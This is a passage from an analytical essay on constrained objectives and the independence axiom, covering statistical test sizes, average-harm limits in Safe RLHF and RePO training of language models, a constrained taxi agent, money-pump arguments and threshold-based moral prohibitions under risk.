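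If the stakes instead stood for the probabilities with which a coin selects each test, the bets would add nothing to the argument, because they would bring back Cox's example and the dispute over whether the coin matters.

Classical statisticians prefer one test to another if the first has a lower expected loss whichever hypothesis is true. Malinsky finds that, even without bets or coin flips, extending this preference to the total loss over several tests conflicts with using a significance level of 0.05 every time.

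The two instruments also illustrate this, because the mean of 16 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose a laboratory tests the same hypothesis once with a single measurement and once with 16. If both tests have a size of 0.05, the laboratory averages 5% false positives when the null hypothesis is true and misses the effect 37.5% of the time when the alternative is true. If the sizes are instead 0.08 for the single measurement and 0.015 for the 16, both error rates fall, to 4.75% and 34.5%.

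Malinsky concludes that, in general, a test's size should shrink as the sample grows. He criticises particle physics because its journals generally accept a claim to have observed a new particle only at a threshold of five standard deviations, or a size of about 3 in 10 million, however much data there is.

This argument is harder to dismiss than the bets, but it has two weak points. First, it adds up errors from tests of the same hypothesis. If the small sample tests a null hypothesis that is true and the large sample tests a different one that is false, using 0.05 for both gives a lower total probability of error than using 0.08 and 0.015. Second, a scientist may care about each result separately. Someone who wants every published finding to have at most a 5% false-positive rate has no reason to accept 8% in one paper because another paper has 1.5%.

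### Error rates as evidence

The statistician Allan Birnbaum defended a related violation by questioning whether error rates describe everything that matters about a test. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, imagines a geneticist who wants to know which of two chromosomes carries a certain gene. The geneticist is indifferent between a test with a 10% chance of error under the first hypothesis and none under the second, and a test with those chances reversed. But he would choose a test with a 5% chance of error under each hypothesis over either of them.

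Tossing a fair coin to choose between the lopsided tests also gives a 5% chance of error under each hypothesis. If error rates were all that mattered, the balanced test would be as good as the coin toss, and by betweenness it couldn't be better than both lopsided tests. Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage used this kind of reasoning to argue for Bayesian statistics.

Birnbaum replies that the balanced test always produces strong evidence for one chromosome or the other, while each lopsided test may produce only weak evidence. He says their argument suits a manufacturer deciding whether to sell a batch of lamps, but a scientist who rejects a hypothesis is reporting evidence rather than taking an action.

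*Decisions as statistical evidence and Birnbaum's 'confidence concept'* (1977) answers this defence by arguing that, if treating tests as decisions is a mistake, Neyman and Pearson's theory makes the same mistake and so can't support standard practice either. That is a fair reply to someone who uses the 0.05 rule because it maximises power, but it has less force against Birnbaum, who admits that no precise theory yet captures his idea of evidence.

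### Language models with a limit on average harm

The same problem arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second model that scores how harmful each response is. Training then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected harm within a limit. Both expectations are averages over the prompts in the training data and the model's possible responses to each one.

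Suppose a model can give either a Safe or a Bold answer to each risky prompt. As in the taxi example, Safe has reward 1 and harm 0, Bold has reward 3 and harm 2, and average harm may not exceed 1. If all the prompts are risky, the best policy is again an equal mixture of the two. Now suppose half the prompts are ones whose answers cause no harm, such as requests for a recipe. The best policy then gives the Bold answer to every risky prompt.

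Developers could instead apply the limit to the average for each prompt, or to every response. The table shows how often the best policy gives the Bold answer to a risky prompt under each kind of limit.

| Share of harmless prompts | Limit on the average over all prompts | Limit on the average for each prompt | Limit on every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1/2 | 1/2 | Never |
| 25% | 2/3 | 1/2 | Never |
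| 50% | Always | 1/2 | Never |

If the model has to give the same kind of answer every time, the limit on the overall average produces exactly the same reversal as in the taxi example, from always Safe to always Bold. The recipe requests are the third option, and when the developers add more of these requests, they change what the model should say about dangerous subjects.

This matters if users' prompts differ from the training prompts. A model might learn to give the Bold answer because half its training prompts were harmless. If 90% of users' prompts were risky, that model would cause an average harm of 1.8, well over the limit of 1.

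These figures leave out the penalty that developers usually give a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. This penalty would make the changes more gradual.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of offsetting "safety compensation". In the methods it studies, a harm score of 0 marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, and the limit on the average is also 0. This limit still allows some unsafe responses, because very safe responses have negative scores that offset the positive scores of unsafe ones. In the paper's example, a model's responses to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit, although the second response is unsafe.

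One training experiment started with a model whose average score was already within the limit but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under a limit on the average score did not make the model safer, but training under a limit on every response reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts negative harm scores as 0, so a very safe response can't offset an unsafe one. It penalises whatever harm remains, raising the penalty during training up to a set maximum. They compared it with Safe RLHF on two small language models. The first two columns of results use the harm model from training, and the last uses GPT-4's judgement on a different selection of prompts.

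| Model and training | Average harm score | Safe responses, by harm model | Safe responses, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

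RePO also kept both models at least as helpful as before, by the reward model's scores, while Safe RLHF made both slightly less helpful.

With Safe RLHF, Llama's average score was comfortably within the limit of 0, but nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The comparison with RePO is less clear because RePO also lowered the average score. Some of RePO's advantage may come from making the models more cautious in general, rather than from preventing safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones.

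Peng and colleagues' results show that an average limit allows unsafe responses. They didn't test whether adding harmless prompts makes a model respond less cautiously to risky ones, which would require varying the share of harmless prompts while keeping the risky ones the same. That prediction comes from the arithmetic. It also concerns a model whose average score is at the limit, whereas the models in the table had average scores far below it.

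### Where to apply the penalty

Counting only positive harm makes the limit a zero-tolerance constraint, which is compatible with independence if avoiding harm always takes priority over helpfulness. But RePO's penalty has a maximum, so in practice a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small harm.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also ignores negative values, but does so after averaging. Its penalty applies only if the average harm over all prompts exceeds the limit, so harmless prompts can still offset harmful answers.

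Even with a fixed penalty, it matters whether the penalty is applied before or after averaging. Suppose the penalty is 3 for each unit of average harm above the limit of 1, and a model answers all risky prompts the same way. If all the prompts are risky, the Safe policy scores 1 and the Bold policy scores 3 − 3 = 0. If half are harmless, the Bold policy's average harm falls to 1 and the penalty disappears. Excluding the reward from the harmless prompts, which is the same for both policies, Safe then scores 0.5 and Bold scores 1.5, so the preference reverses. If the penalty is instead applied to each response before averaging, Bold scores 0 on every risky prompt, and Safe always wins regardless of how many prompts are harmless.

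*Certifiable Safe RLHF* defends the average by arguing that enforcing the limit on every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst response the model could give. Peng and colleagues also concede that finding a model with no unsafe responses is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to a limit on every response. A limit on the average for each prompt would tolerate an occasional bad answer without letting harmless answers to recipe requests offset it, although the model would still gain by randomising between the Safe and Bold answers to the same risky prompt.

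## Does violating independence make a constrained agent irrational?

Whether the violation is irrational depends on whether rationality requires ranking options consistently, satisfying the independence axiom, or never accepting trades that are sure to lose. A constrained agent ranks options consistently once someone specifies how it ranks infeasible ones. It violates independence whenever the limit leaves some slack and can reduce the agent's reward. Whether it avoids sure losses depends on how it plans. The main disagreement is over whether violating independence matters.

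### Three kinds of coherence

Suppose the taxi ranks infeasible options by how far they exceed the limit and breaks ties by reward. It then ranks the five options in the order Edge, Safe, Idle, Bold, Breach. Its ranking of these and all other lotteries is complete and transitive.

An agent that always picks the highest-ranked available option chooses consistently from different menus. If it picks an option from one menu, it still picks that option after other options are removed. The taxi takes Edge from all five options, and it still takes Edge if we remove Bold or Idle. If we remove Edge, it takes Safe, whether or not Bold is available.

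*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls the third von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but that name usually refers to conditions on menus, like this one. The constrained agent satisfies the menu condition and violates the independence axiom. The broken charger reverses the agent's preference without making its menu choices inconsistent, because the two menus contain different lotteries. One menu offers Safe and Bold, and the other offers a mixture of each with Idle.

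Since the ranking has no cycles, nobody can extract money from the agent through a cycle of trades among fixed lotteries. The money pump in the coin example works only because the agent learns something between trades and then reapplies its limit. An agent that has the same ranking but carries its budget forward turns down the second trade, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether an agent will accept a sure loss.

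### Treating the limit as a restriction on the options

One defence of the constrained agent is that it has an ordinary preference for more reward, and the limit only determines which options it may choose from. A shopper who buys a bicycle because they can't afford a car may still prefer cars. On this view, choosing Safe over Bold doesn't show that the taxi prefers Safe.

The mathematics supports this defence. Any mixture of feasible lotteries is feasible, so the axioms make sense within the feasible set, and ranking that set by expected reward satisfies all four. For example, continuity requires some mixture of Edge and Idle to be as good as Safe. A one-third chance of Edge gives (1, ⅓), which has the same reward as Safe and is within the limit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of lotteries that is closed under mixing, including this one.

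The resulting utility function also assigns a value to Bold. The equal mixture of Bold and Idle is feasible and has an expected reward of 1.5, and since Idle has a utility of 0, Bold must have a utility of 3. According to this defence, the taxi values Bold exactly as much as Edge and three times as much as Safe, and only the limit stops it from choosing Bold.

The defence isn't available for a cap on variance, because a mixture of two feasible lotteries can exceed such a cap.

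A more general objection is that the taxi, unlike the shopper, could choose the option it turns down, since nothing physically prevents it from using fast roads all day. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, so they would have to treat a limit that the agent could break but doesn't as part of its goal.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argues that preferences can depend on how a choice is made and who makes it. One of his examples is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host gave them the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it for themselves. Sen models such a person as first narrowing the menu to the permissible options and then choosing the best of those. He also shows how to describe the same behaviour as maximising an "as if" preference that has the restriction built in. For a fixed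 limit on expected cost, the constrained preference is an "as if" preference of this kind.

We can tell which description is right from the agent's attitude to other people's choices, but not from its own choices from menus. If the limit only restricts what the taxi may choose, the taxi should be as pleased as Sen's guest when the owner sends it out on fast roads, and it has a reason to want the limit raised. If the limit is part of what the taxi wants, it has no such reason. The usual formulation of a constrained objective fits the second description better, because it counts every unit of cost, whoever causes it. The owner's test drives use up the taxi's allowance even though the taxi didn't choose them.

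In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which rule out certain acts whatever goal a person is pursuing. These constraints apply only to a person's own conduct. They forbid violating one person's rights to stop others from violating five people's, which someone trying to minimise rights violations might do. This has the form of a constrained problem, in which the agent pursues a goal using only permitted acts. But a limit on average cost lets idle days make up for days of Bold, whereas nobody earns permission to violate a right by behaving well on other days. Nozick's argument therefore supports a zero-tolerance constraint on the agent's own acts better than a limit on an average.

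According to the defence, the taxi's reversal is a change in what the taxi may do, not in what it prefers. Even if we accept this, someone still has to decide whether permission to take Bold on heads lapses once the coin has landed.

### The case for requiring independence

Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent must satisfy independence. Peter Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* derives the axiom from assumptions about decision trees, which show choices and chance events in the order they occur. Two of these assumptions matter here:

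- The lottery an agent ends up with depends only on which lotteries the tree makes available, not on the order of choices and chance events.
- An agent that has reached some point in a tree chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.

In the coin example, the taxi can't satisfy both assumptions. If it reapplies its limit after heads, it violates the first, because it takes Bold when it chooses before the toss and Safe when it chooses afterwards. If it carries its budget forward, it violates the second, because after heads it takes Bold, which it would reject on an ordinary day.

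In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends independence with money pumps that also work on agents who look ahead. A taxi that foresees it will take Safe after heads would pay 0.1 before the toss to commit itself to Bold. This gives it (1.4, 1) instead of (0.5, 0). But it could have had (1.5, 1) by paying nothing and taking Bold after heads. However the coin lands, the taxi is 0.1 worse off than it would have been under that plan.

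A resolute agent avoids this loss by carrying out the plan without paying. Gustafsson replies that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, so an earlier plan gives the agent no reason to take Bold. This is close to Hammond's assumption that the agent should treat the rest of the tree as the whole problem. The money pump therefore won't persuade someone who already rejects that assumption.

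If rationality requires independence, a limit with slack can't accurately represent what the designer wants, and the designer should replace it with a penalty on cost or give avoiding cost strict priority. The penalty can also rise with the total cost in each history. For example, the first emergency stop of the day could carry no penalty and the second a penalty of 3. Safe would then score 1, and Bold would score 3 − 3 = 0. Mixing each 50-50 with Idle would halve both scores, so the taxi would still prefer Safe.

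Critics usually object that a fixed penalty for each stop leads to more than one stop a day in towns where driving fast gains many passengers. Someone who accepts independence can reply that the taxi should behave this way. If a stop is as bad as losing 10 passengers, the taxi should risk more stops where each one gains it 20. This reply is convincing if the designer knows how bad a stop is, but many designers use a limit because they don't know or because a regulator requires one.

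Bowling and colleagues claim only that constrained MDPs don't always respect their notion of goals and purposes. They don't call designers who use these MDPs irrational. In response to psychological evidence that people break the axioms, they say that expressing a goal is different from behaving in pursuit of it, and that their theorem assumes goals can be expressed rationally.

That reply works for someone who has a coherent goal and pursues it badly, but not for a constrained objective, because the designer uses the limit to express the goal. The theorem implies that either constrained objectives aren't goals or the reward hypothesis is false, but it doesn't settle which.

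### The case against requiring it

Critics of the axiom usually reject the assumption that an agent should judge each branch of a plan on its own. McClennen's resolute agent and Machina's agent both consider what could have happened, so they can violate independence without accepting a sure loss. The taxi can do the same by keeping to its plan or tracking its budget.

A sure loss also requires someone to offer the right trades. In the comments on Armstrong's forum post *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, one reader objects that preferring one lottery ticket to another doesn't oblige anyone to swap tickets on demand. Another replies that if you wouldn't make the trade when offered, you hardly have a preference. Both have a point, but the taxi's owner mainly needs to know whether anyone could offer such trades.

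The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a different argument in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She holds that a person may reasonably care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a whole gamble. Suppose a gamble pays a better outcome worth y with probability p and a worse outcome worth x otherwise. In her theory it is worth

x + r(p)(y − x),

where the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a coin toss between 0 and 10 is worth 2.5 instead of 5. Attitudes like this can produce Allais's choices. Buchak argues that they aren't irrational, because knowing how much you value each outcome and how likely it is doesn't settle how much weight the worst case should get.

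The constrained agent also cares about a feature of the whole lottery, its average cost. But it is harder to defend than the agents Buchak and Machina describe, because those agents respect stochastic dominance, which means that replacing an outcome with one they rank higher never makes a gamble worse for them. The taxi violates this condition. It ranks a sure day of Safe above a sure day of Bold, yet it ranks a coin toss between Safe and Idle below a coin toss between Bold and Idle.

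Machina also showed in 1982 that much of expected utility theory still holds without independence if preferences change smoothly as probabilities change. This result doesn't apply to the constrained agent at its limit, where a tiny change in probability moves a lottery from near the top of the agent's ranking to near the bottom.

A defender can answer the point about dominance by saying that the taxi objects only to an average above the limit, not to Bold itself. The taxi still respects dominance in terms of reward and cost, since it never ranks a lottery lower when one history is replaced by another with at least as much reward and no more cost. This answer makes sense if the average covers many days that all take place. If there is only one day, it is hard to see what objection the taxi could have to Bold except its two stops, and those are just as bad when a coin toss leads to them.

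### When many choices share one limit

Armstrong argues that even an agent that rejects independence should follow expected utility in most of its choices if it faces many gambles. He assumes that the agent isn't risk-loving and that it values a gamble at close to its average if the spread is small enough relative to it. Such an agent must accept nearly all of a long series of statistically independent gambles if their averages are all above some positive amount and their spreads are bounded.

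For example, a single bet with an average gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 is very risky. The total gain from ten thousand independent bets like this has an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, so the standard deviation falls from ten times the average to a tenth of it.

Armstrong's theorem concerns a single utility function and doesn't cover constraints. But sharing one constraint across many choices has a similar effect. Suppose the taxi splits its days equally among the three towns from the earlier example and must average at most one stop a day across all of them.

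| Town | Cautious | Fast | Best plan with a limit in each town | Best plan with one shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | Fast half the time | Fast half the time |
| Busy | (1, 0) | (5, 2) | Fast half the time | Always fast |
| Quiet | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1) | Always fast | Always cautious |

With a limit in each town, the average reward is (2 + 3 + 1.5)/3, or about 2.17. With one shared limit, it is (2 + 5 + 1)/3, or about 2.67. A penalty of 1 per stop now leads to the right choice in the busy and quiet towns and leaves the taxi indifferent in the ordinary one. The taxi therefore acts like an expected utility maximiser except where it has to randomise to use up the rest of its allowance. With many small towns of different kinds, that exception would affect only a small share of its days.

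The price still isn't a fixed part of the taxi's goal. If the taxi stopped working in the ordinary and quiet towns, the right price would rise to 2. The taxi would then drive fast in the busy town only half the time, even though nothing about that town had changed.

### Constrained goals in machines and organisms

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* includes the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should re-examine, though it concedes that this one is hardly a dogma. It urges designers to ask whether their goal should have to obey the axioms before they write down a reward. The kinds of objective it suggests considering include constraints, risk, logical goals and open-ended goals.

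The paper argues only briefly against independence, saying that the axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives and citing Allais. This is a good reason to let designers use other objectives, but it doesn't show that the constrained agent's reversals are reasonable, because those reversals have nothing to do with sensitivity to risk.

Hamidi and Deacon make the stronger claim that living things have constrained goals by nature. A bacterium has to regulate its temperature, acidity and salt balance while moving towards food. They grant that having several drives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and the state can include any circumstances that change their relative importance. But they think the form of each drive can't be reduced to a single reward. They argue that because an organism dies if its temperature goes too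 far in either direction, the drive to regulate it works as a minimum standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximise.

This is a plausible description of organisms, but it doesn't establish a limit on an average. Lethal limits apply to each history. A bacterium that is fatally cold half the time and fatally hot the other half dies in both cases, even though its average temperature is comfortable. A utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying represents these limits without violating independence. To get the reversal, an organism would have to accept a fixed positive chance of death and then gather as much food as possible within it. Hamidi and Deacon describe foraging within a "survival budget", but lethal limits don't explain why an organism would have one.

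Even if evolution did produce such organisms, this would show that constrained goals are common, not that they are rational. Hamidi and Deacon use the axioms to describe a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis wasn't designed to cover, and they say they aren't contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

### Moral prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about absolute prohibitions, such as a rule against knowingly punishing an innocent person, whatever good it would do. It isn't obvious how such a rule applies to a defendant who is probably guilty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possibilities:

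- The rule prohibits any act with some chance of punishing an innocent person, so courts can never convict anyone.
- The rule prohibits only acts that are certain to do so, and it almost never applies.
- The rule prohibits acts whose chance of doing so exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, a large enough benefit can justify the act.

The third possibility is a limit on the probability of a bad event, like a cap on the taxi's chance of a collision. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that such a limit leads to contradictory verdicts. In their example, as Huemer reports it, a skier is about to kill several people, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose the limit on the chance of killing an innocent person is 10%, and two such skiers threaten different groups, each with an 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is permissible, whether or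 not one shoots the other. But shooting both is prohibited, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

Huemer objects that if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not the agent does the other, doing both must be appropriate too. This principle doesn't cover cases where each act is appropriate only if the agent doesn't do the other, such as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off.

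This argument differs slightly from the argument from independence, because doing two acts adds their risks, whereas mixing two lotteries averages them. But a threshold causes problems with mixing too, because tossing a coin to decide whether to do a prohibited act can bring the risk below the threshold, as it did with the cap on collisions.

### Can a prohibition keep its threshold?

A defender of the threshold could treat it as an overall limit on a person's acts taken together, so that shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. Huemer replies that an overall limit would rule out any realistic system of criminal justice. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 0.01%, a thousandth of the threshold. If every case carries that much risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person passes 10% after 1,054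 convictions. Counting each juror's convictions separately doesn't help much, because jurors on the same case would then need different standards of proof, depending on their past service.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) instead reject the idea that the prohibition covers the combined risk to different people. They base moral constraints on the status of individual persons. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if innocent, but no single person faces the combined 15% chance of being wronged. Applying the threshold to each person separately therefore allows both shots.

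Huemer finds two difficulties with applying a threshold to each person. Two acts may each put the same person at risk, which brings the original problem back. He also imagines a soldier who can end a war, and save many more lives than it costs, in one of three ways:

- Shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- Bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are all non-combatants with a probability of 10% and all combatants otherwise.
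- Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

A threshold of 10% per person prohibits only the first option. Nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% chance of being killed, although a million people are certain to die.

The third option is another case in which a mixture of prohibited acts is permissible. Destroying any particular city is prohibited because its residents would face certain death. Choosing the city at random spreads the risk across ten cities, each with its own limit, and stays within every limit. A mixture of infeasible options can be feasible under several limits on expected cost, but never under a single one. One could add a limit on the total number of deaths, but this would bring back the sums of risk that Aboodi and colleagues wanted to exclude.

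Another way to avoid the threshold is to prohibit only things that people can be sure they aren't doing, which would make zero tolerance workable. For example, a pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die but may know that he doesn't intend to kill them. Huemer answers that the uncertainty returns when someone intentionally harms a person who may be innocent. The rule then needs a threshold for how likely innocence must be before the harm is prohibited.

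Huemer would give up the claim that no amount of benefit can outweigh a wrong. If an act is certain to punish an innocent person, that counts against it with some finite weight W, and a probability p of doing so counts with weight pW. W can be so large that only extreme circumstances justify the act. This is like replacing the taxi's limit with a finite penalty.

### Absolute priority with ordinary expected utility

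*Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) argues that one can keep absolute priority and still use orthodox expected utility theory by giving up the assumption that lesser benefits keep their full value however many there are. If each additional benefit is worth less than the one before, their total value can approach a limit without passing it. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* also sets out this approach.

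Suppose that saving a life is worth 1 and that preventing any number of headaches is worth less than 0.01. Preventing headaches can then never justify a certain death, but it may justify a small risk of death. If preventing a million headaches is worth 0.006, it justifies a 0.5% risk of death, which is an expected loss of 0.005. Preventing a second million may add only 0.0024, which doesn't justify another 0.5% risk. The second act is permissible only if one hasn't done the first, so the case no longer meets Huemer's "whether or not" condition, and the contradiction disappears.

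Lee-Stronach agrees with the critics about fixed thresholds. He proves that no theory can judge every act, permit some risks, absolutely prohibit others on the basis of the act alone, and still treat morally equivalent acts alike. His proof covers thresholds on expectations as well as probabilities, so it applies to a limit on expected cost. He also considers forced choices in which every option exceeds a fixed threshold and is therefore prohibited, even if one is plainly less wrong than the others. A constrained agent avoids this particular problem if it ranks infeasible options by how far they exceed the limit.

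Lee-Stronach finds that a strict priority for doing right over doing good also passes his tests, although even the slightest chance of doing right then outweighs any amount of good. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) likewise argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

The main objection to the ceiling, which Lee-Stronach raises himself, is that it seems arbitrary. Relieving one person's headache shouldn't matter less because a million other people have also been relieved of theirs. He answers that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong, so happiness achieved by torturing a child has little or no moral value. This explains why benefits can't justify the wrong that produced them, but it explains less well why relieving the second million headaches should count for less than relieving the first when the act carries only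 a small risk to anyone.

The objection is weaker for a taxi, because an owner may really gain less from each extra passenger. Suppose a day's passengers add at most 10 to the owner's utility, however many there are, and a collision subtracts 200. No day's work can then justify a collision risk above 5%, and most days justify only a much lower risk. This utility function acts something like a safety limit, but it satisfies independence and continuity, and a day in the garage never makes a risky drive more acceptable.
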